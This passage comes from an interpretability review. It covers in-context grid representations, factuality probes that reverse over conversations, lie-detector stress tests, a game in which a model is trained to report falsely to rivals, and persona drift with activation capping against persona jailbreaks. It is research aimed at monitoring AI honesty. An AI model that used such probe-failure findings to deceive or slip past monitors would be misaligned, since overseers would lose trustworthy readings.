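Park and colleagues also changed the last word's activation directly, setting its first two principal components to their average values for another word on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 57% of cases, or 68% when they set three components, compared with 17% when they changed nothing. These components affect the prediction, though Park and colleagues say they don't fully explain it. Because the components also distinguish the words, the change may simply result in later layers processing "apple" as "sand", and those layers could then copy whatever followed "sand".

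### How copying could draw a grid

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) proposes that two well-known kinds of attention head explain both results. The standard reference for this mechanism is *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). Suppose the text contains "apple bird" and later returns to "apple".

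1. At "bird", a previous-token head attends to the token just before it and adds information about "apple" to the activation.
2. At the second "apple", an induction head looks for earlier positions whose activations show that "apple" came before them. It finds "bird" and raises the probability of "bird" as the next word.

Every step of the walk goes to a neighbour, so every word recalled this way is a valid prediction. If "house" has also followed "apple", the heads can divide the probability between the two successors. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traced such a circuit in a small transformer, which gave more probability to successors that had occurred more often.

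The same previous-token heads could produce the layout. If each word's activation contains some of the word before it, then its centroid contains a mixture of its neighbours. Arditi imitated this with 16 random vectors $e_i$ of 4,096 entries each, adding to each one the average of its neighbours' vectors:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j.$$

PCA showed no pattern before this step and a clear grid after it. Applying the same step to the three scattered words shows why. Apple moves to (0, 0) + (4, 0) = (4, 0), and milk moves to (0, 3) + (4, 0) = (4, 3). Bird gains the average of apple and milk and moves to (4, 1.5), halfway between their new positions. One round of mixing puts the words in order on a line and lowers the energy ratio from 0.82 to its minimum of 0.33.

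On a ring of ten words, mixing strengthens patterns that change slowly around the ring. It multiplies a pattern with *k* cycles by $1 + \cos(2\pi k/10)$, so a pattern with one cycle grows by a factor of 1.81, while one that alternates from word to word disappears. PCA then picks out the two one-cycle patterns, a sine and a cosine, which form a circle when plotted against each other.

Real activations show signs of this mixing. When "math" followed "plane", its activation in Llama tended to lie between the centroids of the two words. But the toy model is much simpler than a real one, where a head passes information through a matrix that keeps only some directions and many layers then transform the result. Arditi also acknowledges a problem with timing, because previous-token heads are active from the start of the text but the grid becomes clear only much later.

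### Removing the heads

To test the explanation, Arditi gave Llama-3.1-8B random sequences of 32 tokens, each repeated once. Induction heads and previous-token heads have distinctive attention patterns on such sequences, so Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads by how strongly they showed each pattern. Arditi then zeroed the outputs of the highest-ranked heads during the grid task and averaged accuracy over 16 walks.

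| Heads removed | Accuracy | Layout at layer 26 |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear grid |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Grid still visible |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Grid disrupted |

The random heads came from outside the top 32 of both rankings, and the result is an average over four sets. Removing 32 heads is therefore not enough by itself to cause the large drops. The control can't rule out that other abilities are lost along with copying, because the random heads may contribute less to the model in general.

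Previous-token heads may also do more than pass on one word. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found evidence that they help build up information about longer stretches of context in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Removing 32 of them could therefore destroy a learned map, not just a simple mixture of neighbours.

The more informative result is that removing 32 induction heads left the grid visible but cut accuracy by more than half, so the layout alone is not enough for good predictions. The layout could still help in the intact model if these heads use it. Even without these heads, accuracy stayed at about twice the chance level and kept rising with context, which might be due to weaker induction heads or another mechanism.

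### Removing the layout

In a reply on a personal blog, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome removed the layout rather than the heads from Llama-3.1-8B. Ransome combined the leading components from ten walks over the same grid into three directions and deleted them from the activations. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting three random directions left it at 89.7%.

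Some of this loss came on top of the loss from removing heads. Accuracy was 28% without the top 32 previous-token heads, and deleting the three directions as well reduced it to 20%, close to the chance level of 18.8%. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part, but not all, of how these heads help the model.

The random control is too easy to pass. Three random directions out of 4,096 contain on average 0.07% of an activation's squared length, so deleting them hardly changes the activation. The three layout directions were chosen because the words differ strongly along them, so deleting them makes the words harder to tell apart, which should hurt copying too. A better control would delete directions along which the words differ just as much but are not arranged like the grid.

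Ransome's other result supports Arditi. The leading directions were similar from one walk to the next when the same words kept their places on the grid, but barely aligned when the words were rearranged. Mixing predicts this because a word's activation shifts towards those of its neighbours, and rearranging the words changes which words are neighbours. Directions fitted to one grid therefore can't be assumed to work on another, even with the same words.

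### Predicting steps the model has not seen

If the model only copies word pairs, it should fail whenever it needs a pair that hasn't appeared. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, tried to separate copying from knowledge of the graph in Gemma-2-27B. They ended each long walk on a 6×6 grid with five test words. No four-word sequence from this test had occurred before.

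The model gave the correct neighbours clearly higher scores than other words. Showing it the whole test sequence once near the start made almost no difference (0.1 standard deviations). The researchers conclude that the model doesn't rely only on copying.

That is good evidence against recall of whole sequences, but the induction heads described by Arditi rely only on pairs. The grid has 60 neighbouring pairs, or 120 possible steps, so a walk of about 1,000 tokens contains each step eight or nine times on average. One more occurrence should make little difference to a model that copies pairs.

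Hosseini and colleagues also designed a harder version, in which each place on a 4×4 grid has four words with related meanings. Some word pairs in the test never appear in the walk. Exact copying fails on these pairs, but an induction head that treats "dog" as a near match for "cat" could still succeed. Using unrelated words at each place would better test whether the model has inferred the grid.

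The same study found that the path through activation space became straighter as the walk grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Mixing can straighten a path even without a map. For a series of unrelated vectors of equal length, the angle between one step and the next is 120 degrees, where 0 would be a straight line. If each vector also includes the one before it, the angle falls to 90 degrees. But mixing would have to get stronger along the text to explain why the path straightens as context grows.

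### Can the model use the arrangement elsewhere?

Lepori and colleagues asked whether models can use the arrangement for anything besides continuing the walk. They tested the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo-2-13B, on grids and on lines of 16 or 25 words. The arrangements generally formed with enough context, but some formed early and then deteriorated.

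In one condition, the walk was in the model's own partly written reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply. The models predicted well in the first condition but struggled in the second, even with longer walks, although the layout was at least as clear as in the first.

Arditi's account fits this result well. In the second condition, formatting tokens separate the last word of the walk from the reply. An induction head that looks for earlier copies of the current token would then look for copies of a formatting token instead of copies of "apple". A usable map of the grid should still have worked despite a gap of a few tokens.

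A further task required the model to use the layout of the words. After the walk, the model saw examples of a rule, such as moving from each word to the one two places below it, and had to apply the rule to a new word. On the 4×4 grid, accuracy was about 40% for both one-place and two-place moves. For one-place moves, choosing at random among the neighbours seen in the walk would already give 33%.

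The pairs for two places never occur in the walk, but a model could score about as well on them by elimination. The 4×4 grid has only eight such pairs, and the prompt uses six as examples. Those six cover 12 of the 16 words and the question contains another, so a model that guessed among the remaining three would be right a third of the time. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so they could often learn the rule with that information.

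Lepori and colleagues call the representations largely "inert" because they can be detected but the model makes little use of them. The layout was also weaker at the words in the examples than at the same words in the walk. Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on lines but failed on grids. Their activations were not available, so the results can't show whether these models had formed a layout.

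Other studies are more compatible with a learned structure. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether relations learned in one context can be rotated to fit another and still affect the output. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) reports evidence that induction circuits and Bayesian updating both contribute. For the original grid task, copying explains most of the accuracy and mixing can explain the picture, but neither has been shown to explain all the results.

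### Facts addressed by order of mention

In a random walk, the same word appears at many positions, so averaging over those positions largely removes the effect of the order in which words first appeared. A list of facts has a more stable order. Zhou (2026) found in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* that this order can organise the activations more strongly than the names in the facts do.

Zhou gave models lists such as "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth." and asked what one of the people eats. The measurement is the activation at the last token of the prompt. Switching the question from Petra to Freya changes this activation, and the average change over many lists is what Zhou calls an ordinal vector. The hypothesis is that

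$$h(C, q) \approx c_C + a_p,$$

where $c_C$ depends on the list *C*, and $a_p$ depends only on whether question *q* concerns the first fact, the second, and so on. The difference between two questions about one list is then $a_2 - a_1$, whatever names and foods it contains.

To test this, Zhou calculated vectors from some lists and added them to the activations for new lists of four facts. If the vector from the first fact to the second works, the model should answer a question about Petra with Freya's food.

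| Result | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the ordinal vector and the change for new names | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Cosine between ordinal vectors when the two facts swap places | −0.93 | −0.82 | −0.85 |
| Variation between questions explained by order of mention | 66% | 29% | 49% |
| Intended answer after adding the ordinal vector | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
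| Intended answer after adding the list's own change | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |

All three models were instruction-tuned. The first two rows use lists of two facts, and the others use four. Random vectors of the same length produced the intended answer in at most 0.01% of cases. The named person explained none of the variation between questions in new lists. So the shared order is real in all three models, but Llama's low success rate shows that one common vector captures only part of what Llama uses.

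"Order" means the order of facts, not the number of tokens or names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. The activation for a question about her was closer to the average for second facts in 96% to 99% of cases. Zhou also added filler text to separate order from distance in tokens. In Qwen, the vector selected the fact with the right order 72 percentage points more often than the fact at the original distance. The gap was smaller in Gemma and Llama.

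These addresses form differently from the grid. In lists of eight facts, removing the later facts hardly changed the direction from the first fact's address to the address of another remaining fact (median cosine 0.99). New facts extend the arrangement without rotating the existing part. However, later addresses are closer together, and the vectors reach them less reliably than they reach the first.

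Zhou reads and changes the activation at only one token, so the study doesn't show how a fact's representation changes along the text, but it does show that the order of facts can affect the geometry even at a fixed reading position. If every prompt lists the weekdays from Monday to Sunday before asking about one of them, a neat curve at the last token could represent places in the list instead of days of the week. Subtracting the average activation at each token position wouldn't remove this effect, because the place in the list varies with the day the question is about. Shuffling the list would separate a day's place in the list from the day itself.

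## Does a concept direction keep its meaning through a conversation?

A conversation can change the answers a model gives, and a concept direction fitted on short prompts may then stop tracking the concept. Lampinen and colleagues found that in Gemma 3 27B, a factuality direction reversed for questions about the conversation's topic but held for unrelated ones. The model may have begun to encode truth differently or to play a different role, or the direction may never have measured factuality. Later studies make some of these explanations more likely than others.

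### Scoring both answers to a question

Lampinen and colleagues count a user's message and the reply as one turn, and the empty prompt as turn 0. At a chosen turn, they append a yes/no question and read the answer token once with "Yes" and once with "No", so they also get a reading for the answer Gemma would not have chosen.

Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", have answers that no conversation should change. Other questions, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (the felt qualities of conscious experience), concern the topic of a particular conversation. A language model wrote the questions, then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was correct. The researchers removed unclear cases by hand and balanced the sets so that "Yes" is correct about half the time.

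They fitted a logistic regression to 90% of the generic questions and held out the rest. The regression gives answer *a* to question *q* a score φ(*q*, *a*), which is positive if it classifies the answer as factual. The margin compares the factual answer $a_i^+$ with the other answer $a_i^-$ and adds up the differences:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right].$$

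Here is an invented example with two questions.

| Question | Factual answer | Turn 0: factual, other | Difference | Later: factual, other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you experience qualia? | No | 3, −2 | 5 | −4, 0 | −4 |
| Do you lack subjective experience? | Yes | 2, −1 | 3 | −3, −1 | −2 |
| Margin | | | 8 | | −6 |

A shift that both answers share doesn't change the margin. Subtracting 2 from every score at turn 0 still gives a margin of 8. A general preference for "Yes" also cancels, because the questions are balanced. Adding 4 to both "Yes" scores at turn 0 changes the differences to 1 and 7, which still add up to 8. In the shop example, an offset from the surrounding text could explain a reversed reading, but it can't explain a reversed margin, because both answers follow the same text.

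However, the margin does not show such shifts, which matter to anyone who uses a fixed threshold. In the example, no answer scores above zero at the later turn, so a monitor that accepts only positive scores would reject both answers to both questions. Lampinen and colleagues saw a milder shift of this kind after a conversation about consciousness, when scores fell somewhat for both factual and non-factual answers.

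### What opposite day rules out

The opposite-day prompt that reversed the first factuality direction has three turns. In the first, the user announces opposite day and the scripted reply says that it is *not* opposite day. The other two are example questions with false answers. The separation between factual and non-factual answers shrank substantially after the announcement and reversed after the examples. An ethics direction fitted in the same way also reversed. Gemma's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

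That first direction may have tracked the answer the situation calls for, which in an ordinary chat is also the true one. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, makes this argument exact with a game in which a model should report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same label, so a probe fitted there could be a probe for either. With rivals, the labels are opposites, and the same probe must satisfy

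$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

A probe that scores near zero for truth is therefore excellent at detecting the prescribed answer. In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to play the game, probes fitted on allies scored 0.006 for truth on rival trials at the final layer. Probes fitted on allies and rivals together scored 1.000 on the same activations. These probes had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt states the bit, so they may only be detecting a copy of it. But the information was clearly still in the activations, despite the first probes' near-zero score.

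Lampinen and colleagues had used much the same remedy. They added opposite-day versions of the generic questions, labelled by the real facts, to the training set and used the resulting direction in their main experiments. A direction that tracks the answer expected in context would fail on those examples.

This check doesn't rule out the possibility that the direction tracks what the speaker believes. On opposite day, a speaker who says that the Earth is larger than the sun still knows that it isn't, so the speaker's beliefs match the label on every training example, with or without the game. A direction that tracks those beliefs would pass the check and could still reverse in a conversation where they change.

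### Two conversations that reversed the reading

In their main tests, Lampinen and colleagues used part of a published conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness, and a role play about the spiritual power of chakras in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. Other models had written the replies, but the researchers presented them to Gemma as its own. In both cases, the margin stayed positive for generic questions but became negative for questions about the topic.

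Gemma's answers changed along with the readings. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | |
| Chakras | 77.8 | | | 0 |

The 0% score is more revealing than one near 50%, because a model that always said "Yes" would get half of the balanced questions right. To get them all wrong, Gemma must still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The result for consciousness is closer to guessing, and the label "factual" is more debatable there, so the researchers added the chakra conversation. Whether a question is generic seems to depend on the conversation. Questions about the model's identity count as generic, but accuracy on them fell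 to 63.3% after a conversation in which the model had called itself a god.

General facts appear stable partly because of the method. Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer that worked best for held-out generic questions, and they included the test conversations when making that choice. They didn't use the questions about consciousness and chakras to choose the layer, so the choice can't have caused the reversal on those questions. The difference between the two kinds of question also appeared in every layer from which factuality could be read reliably, starting about a third of the way through the model.

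Several variations show what the reversal depends on:

- When Gemma wrote its own replies to nearly the same user messages about consciousness, the margin reversed in much the same way.
- When the context was a science-fiction story that the user had asked for, the margin changed much less. A story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect, and one about a conscious language model with Gemma's name had somewhat more.
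- In a script where two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the side that was speaking.
- One extra turn at the end of the chakra conversation, in which the model criticised its earlier replies, moved the margin most of the way or part of the way back but not above zero. It also lowered the margin for generic facts, although accuracy on them stayed at 94.8%.

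The stories differ from the conversations in structure as well as in being fictional. Each story is one long reply to one request, while in the conversations the model commits to its claims over several exchanges. Giving Gemma the chakra conversation as a script that a user had pasted in would test the effect of the fictional frame separately.

Gemma 3 12B showed weaker reversals, and the 4B model showed little change. The small model may adapt less or just be worse at using a long context. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, but without any context it got only 52.2% of the consciousness questions right, so the longer tests had no reliable baseline. The evidence for reversal outside opposite day therefore comes from one model family and very few conversations, as Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge. Each new conversation needs its own set of questions.

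### Did the encoding turn?

If the encoding had turned, Gemma would still represent the same facts as true, but along a different direction. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured such turns in four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B. They prompted each model to support or refute a statement, with or without a relevant passage, and took the activation at the last prompt token. The truth vector *v* for a statement is the activation for the true completion minus the one for the false completion. The angle between the vector with context and the vector without it is

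$$\theta = \arccos \frac{v_{\text{context}} \cdot v_{\text{none}}}{\lVert v_{\text{context}} \rVert \, \lVert v_{\text{none}} \rVert}.$$

The two vectors were almost perpendicular in early layers and became much more alike in the middle layers. The angle between them then levelled off or grew again. This angle was larger for passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training than for passages that agreed with it.

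So context seems to affect the direction of truth, and contradiction affects it more. But the angles are hard to interpret because each vector comes from a single statement. If every vector were the sum of a shared direction and an equally long component specific to its prompt, the angle between two vectors would be about 60 degrees even if the shared direction had not changed. A reversal like Gemma's requires an angle of more than 90 degrees.

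The results for Gemma suggest that the encoding of truth does not rotate for all topics. After the chakra conversation, the same direction at the same kind of token still separated true from false answers about physics. The encoding would have to rotate for chakras but not for sound waves, and in the argument script it would have to rotate back whenever the other side spoke. An encoding that depends so closely on the topic and the speaker is hard to distinguish from a change in what the model represents as true for that speaker.

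Fitting a new probe at each turn would not by itself show whether a concept direction keeps its meaning. Jayabahu tried 14 variants of the system prompt for the ally-and-rival game in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes refitted on each variant's ally trials classified truth on rival trials with AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000. A probe fitted once and then frozen stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one variant, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both were perfect on ally trials. Someone with only the refitted probes would have concluded that the prompt changed the representation. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their direction fixed across turns.

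### Did the probe measure something else?

Many truth probes track something that only correlates with truth in their training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, each true answer followed an ordinary assistant prompt and each false answer followed a persona prompt, so a probe could separate the answers based on the prompt alone. The researchers then placed both answers after the same persona prompt, much as Lampinen and colleagues placed both answers after the same conversation.

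Another test used answers in which truth and compliance conflicted. The model had to give the sum of 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the candidate answers were "(13)", which is true but in the wrong format, and "[11]", which is false but in the right format. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data for the probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against compliance |
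|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Statements plus forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Von Klinski and colleagues developed the probe in the last row. Its training data include forced-opposite questions, which come with an instruction to give the factually wrong answer but are labeled according to the facts. This is similar to the opposite-day training that Lampinen and colleagues used. The perfect score on compliance is unsurprising because the training data separate compliance from truth.

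The persona results are more informative. The probe's AUROC stayed at or above 0.900 in all three models, including Gemma 3 27B, where Lampinen and colleagues found their reversals. A direction in that model can evidently keep its sign while the model plays a character with false beliefs. The probe also passed a test in Llama where the persona privately believed something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13. This is evidence against the idea that a direction trained with reversed answers must follow the speaker's views.

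The two studies don't directly contradict each other. The personas came from a system prompt and answered a single question, and the probe read the token that ends the reply rather than the answer token. Von Klinski and colleagues also kept only questions that the models answered correctly as ordinary assistants, while Gemma got 22% of the chakra questions wrong before the conversation began. Running their probe on the chakra conversation would show whether better training data are enough to prevent the reversal.

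*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also suggests that a stable direction can exist even when a particular probe fails. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on lies told when lying was expected had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary kinds of truth, well below chance. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked well on each.

A probe may track whether the model sticks to its answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fitted a probe to the correctness of a model's first answers to short questions, then applied it unchanged after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose when a wrong answer became correct, but it also rose when the model repeated a wrong answer. In one set, the model's answers to 80 distinct questions stayed wrong after the user asked again, and the score rose for 79 of them. Tran concludes that the probe's score correlates with persistence rather than truth.

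This design lacks the paired answers that make the margin useful. If all scores rose in the second turn, repeated errors would score higher than before even with a perfect truth probe. Answers that changed from correct to wrong did score lower, but that could happen even if all scores had risen. A control with shuffled labels makes a general shift less likely, but the shift could lie along this particular direction. The pattern had some support in Llama-3-8B but failed on new questions in four other models, so it is weak evidence about truth probes in general.

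### Is the model playing a part?

Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation. On this account, the conversation determines which character is speaking, and the readings reflect what that character would treat as true. This explains why the margin changed with the speaker in the argument, why it partly recovered when the model switched to the role of critic, and why replayed text had about the same effect as text Gemma wrote itself. It also fits the weak effect of stories, which don't require the model to speak as one of the characters.

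Most of these results could also be explained more narrowly: the model just continues the current speaker's claims, without representing a character that has views on anything else. One could test between the two explanations by asking the model about topics that the character would have views on but the conversation never mentioned. The drop on questions about identity after the chakra conversation may be a sign that the model does represent such a character, although that conversation did touch on what the model is.

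If conversations move a model between roles, it should be possible to measure the role. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations over all its response tokens. The Assistant Axis is the average for the default assistant minus the average over the roles the model fully played. A low projection onto this axis means the model is far from its usual persona.

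Lu and colleagues then had other models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four kinds of topic. Projections stayed in the assistant's range when the topic was coding or writing. In all three models, projections fell much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, a movement the paper calls persona drift. Lampinen and colleagues' conversation about consciousness is one of the kinds that caused this drift.

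The effect may not build up over a conversation, although the word "drift" suggests that it does. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next response's projection, but only about 10% of the variance in its change from the previous response. Lu and colleagues infer that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on where it was before. The quick swings in the argument script are consistent with this. However, the later messages were themselves reactions to the conversation. Changes between similar turns are also small and noisy, which would lower the 10% figure anyway. A regression on both the latest message and the previous projection would test directly whether anything carries over.

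Averaging over response tokens also mixes the model's role with the topic of the response. A reply to a grieving user contains different words from a reply about a software bug, whatever role the model is playing. The axis does predict some behavior beyond style. Models were more likely to answer a harmful request in the second turn when their first turn was far from the assistant end of the axis, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

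*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a simple role account. The study used system prompts to have Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and tested false claims that the figure would have believed, for example that light travels through an invisible ether. The model adopted the identity in every test, but these claims still scored close to other falsehoods on a truth probe. The role had some effect, since the prompts lowered the scores of these claims less than those of falsehoods the figure would have rejected.

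When Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a historical persona, the persona's false beliefs moved only 0.05 of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. The probe was probably sensitive enough to detect a larger change, since falsehoods about historical atrocities moved 0.28 of the way after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which made the model more broadly misaligned. The position of the statements doesn't seem to explain the small change either. The main readings came from statements in the user's message, but placing them in the model's own reply made no significant difference.

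Playing a role therefore isn't enough to reverse a truth reading, but the kind of role may matter. A model prompted to be Darwin is openly pretending, as in the stories that barely affected Gemma, whereas in the chakra conversation the model speaks as itself throughout and claims more and more. This difference would reconcile the two studies, but they also differ in model, probe and length of context. Neither Lampinen and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues measured the factuality margin and the Assistant Axis in the same conversations, which would show whether the two move together.

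### The same push at a different turn

The factuality readings can't show whether the direction affects Gemma's answer, because the researchers take them after the answer is in the text. The question might also shift the role the model is playing. Lampinen and colleagues therefore ran a separate steering experiment at the token before the answer. They fitted a direction there that predicts "Yes" rather than "No" on generic questions, with and without opposite day, and added it to the activation.

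With no context, steering pushed Gemma towards "Yes" on the chakra questions. After the chakra conversation, the same steering pushed it towards "No". On the consciousness questions, steering had a similar effect before and after the conversation.

For a small push of strength α along a direction *v*, the change in the preference for "Yes" over "No" is roughly

$$\Delta \approx \alpha\, v \cdot g_c,$$

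where $g_c$ is the gradient, the direction in which that preference rises fastest in context *c*. Linear steering keeps *v* fixed, but the later layers are not linear, so the gradient depends on the activation they start from and on the rest of the text. If the gradient is (2, 1) with no context and (−1, 2) after a conversation, a push along (1, 0) changes the preference by 2α in the first case and by −α in the second. The push reverses its effect although nothing about *v* has changed.

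This experiment tests a different direction from the factuality direction, at a different token. Lampinen and colleagues say it doesn't establish a causal role for the earlier readings. It does show that success in one long conversation doesn't guarantee success in another. The same caution applies to sparse-autoencoder features, which are usually labeled as if their meaning were constant.

Lu and colleagues got more consistent results by intervening only when the model strayed. With *v* as the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, and τ as the lowest projection they allow, their method changes an activation *h* to

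$$h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0).$$

If τ is 5 and the projection is 2, this adds 3*v* to bring the projection up to 5, but a projection of 8 stays the same. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of projections from a large sample of responses. They applied the method at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. The best settings cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

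Most of that evidence comes from a single system prompt followed by a single request. In Lu and colleagues' case studies of longer conversations, the same settings also reduced harmful replies. So the Assistant Axis keeps enough of its meaning to be useful in those cases, though a threshold taken from pooled responses could be too strict or too lax at particular turns.

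## How can a changing state be followed token by token?

Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of the character count is a good place to start because researchers can agree on how many characters a line of text contains, whereas they can argue about what a truth probe should read after a conversation about chakras. The mean of a list of random numbers and the mood of a story also change along a text, though it is harder to say what the correct reading would be.

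### Counting characters along a line

Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a varied collection of prose and inserted new ones between words, at fixed widths of 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts the breaks correctly with high probability at every width, so it must somehow track how full the line is.

They first looked for it with probes and interventions alone, and made little progress. They had trained the probes on quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They got further with features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. When they averaged each feature's activity at every character count, ten features rose and fell smoothly as the count increased. For most counts, two were active at once, as if the features marked points along a continuous curve. Averaging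 the activations after layer 2 at each count then gave the twisting six-dimensional curve. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features alone produced nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features.

Each centroid averages over tokens from all parts of many texts, so this curve doesn't depend on one choice of token position. But averaging can also hide differences. Some count features split according to line width, so the model may represent a count of 40 characters a little differently in a 50-character column than in a 150-character one.

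The readings are also imprecise. Probes trained on activations after layer 1 to identify the exact character count had a typical error of 5 characters, and the average token is about 4 characters long. A trajectory can therefore show the count rising over a line of text, but two neighbouring readings can't reliably show that it rose by one token's length.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the curve by deleting the directions it occupies from an early layer. Predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. The researchers then changed the count in one prompt, whose last token was 42 characters into its line. With $\mu_c$ as the average activation at count *c*, they replaced the activation *h* by

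$$h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

Changing the represented character count within the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. The researchers changed it at three neighbouring layers and at the last two tokens, keeping the count at the second-to-last token 6 characters lower than at the last. Changing only the last token could have implied that the line grew from 36 to 80 characters in a single word. Steering any running state raises this problem, because later layers can attend to the unchanged values at earlier tokens.

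### Why the count lies on a curve

To break a line in time, the model has to compare the count with the line width, and the curve makes this comparison easier. The activation at each line break encodes the width of the line that just ended. How much an attention head attends to that line break depends on the dot product between a vector computed from the current token and one computed from the line break.

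As a simplification, suppose counts and widths both lie on a circle, with count *i* at angle $i\theta$ and width *k* at angle $k\theta$. If the head first rotates the count by $\varepsilon\theta$, the dot product is

$$\cos\big((i + \varepsilon - k)\theta\big).$$

The dot product is highest when $k - i = \varepsilon$, that is, when ε characters remain. The same rotation works for every width. If counts and widths lay on a straight line instead, the dot product would be proportional to *i* times *k*, so it would grow steadily as the line of text filled up, with no peak near the end.

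Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real curves, each with a different offset. One head's output is similar whether 5 or 17 characters remain, but the sum of several heads' outputs distinguishes the two cases. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

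The first-layer heads make a new estimate of the character count at every token, and the model doesn't seem to add each word's length to the previous total. A smooth trajectory therefore doesn't prove that the model computes each state from the one before it. For the first few tokens of a line, a counting head in the first layer attends to the preceding line break. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output amounts to the number of tokens in the line times four characters, corrected for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, and the sum of the outputs forms the curve. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

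### Estimating a distribution from a list of numbers

The character count follows from the text by simple arithmetic, but many states are estimates that the model has to revise. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied such an estimate in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. Their prompts were lists such as "533,460,689,432", with numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ, its centre, and standard deviation σ, a measure of its spread.

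Llama has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999, so Sarfati and colleagues rounded the numbers and kept them in that range. They took measurements at each comma, where the model predicts the next number. Its probabilities for the 1,000 possible numbers form a distribution whose mean and spread can be compared with the true values. The researchers call this estimate the model's belief.

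The belief starts out almost uniform and matches the true distribution after about 100 numbers. While a histogram of 100 draws with a spread of 100 is still ragged, Llama's output is already a smooth bell curve. The researchers infer from this that the model is biased towards normal distributions. But smoothing the histogram could also produce a bell curve. Earlier work they cite found that language models do something like this, in effect placing a small bump at each number they have seen and adding the bumps up.

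Next, they varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50 with the spread fixed at 100, and varied the spread from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. At layer 14 of 16, PCA showed two smooth curves at right angles, one for the mean and one for the spread. Other models from the Llama, LFM and OLMo families showed similar shapes.

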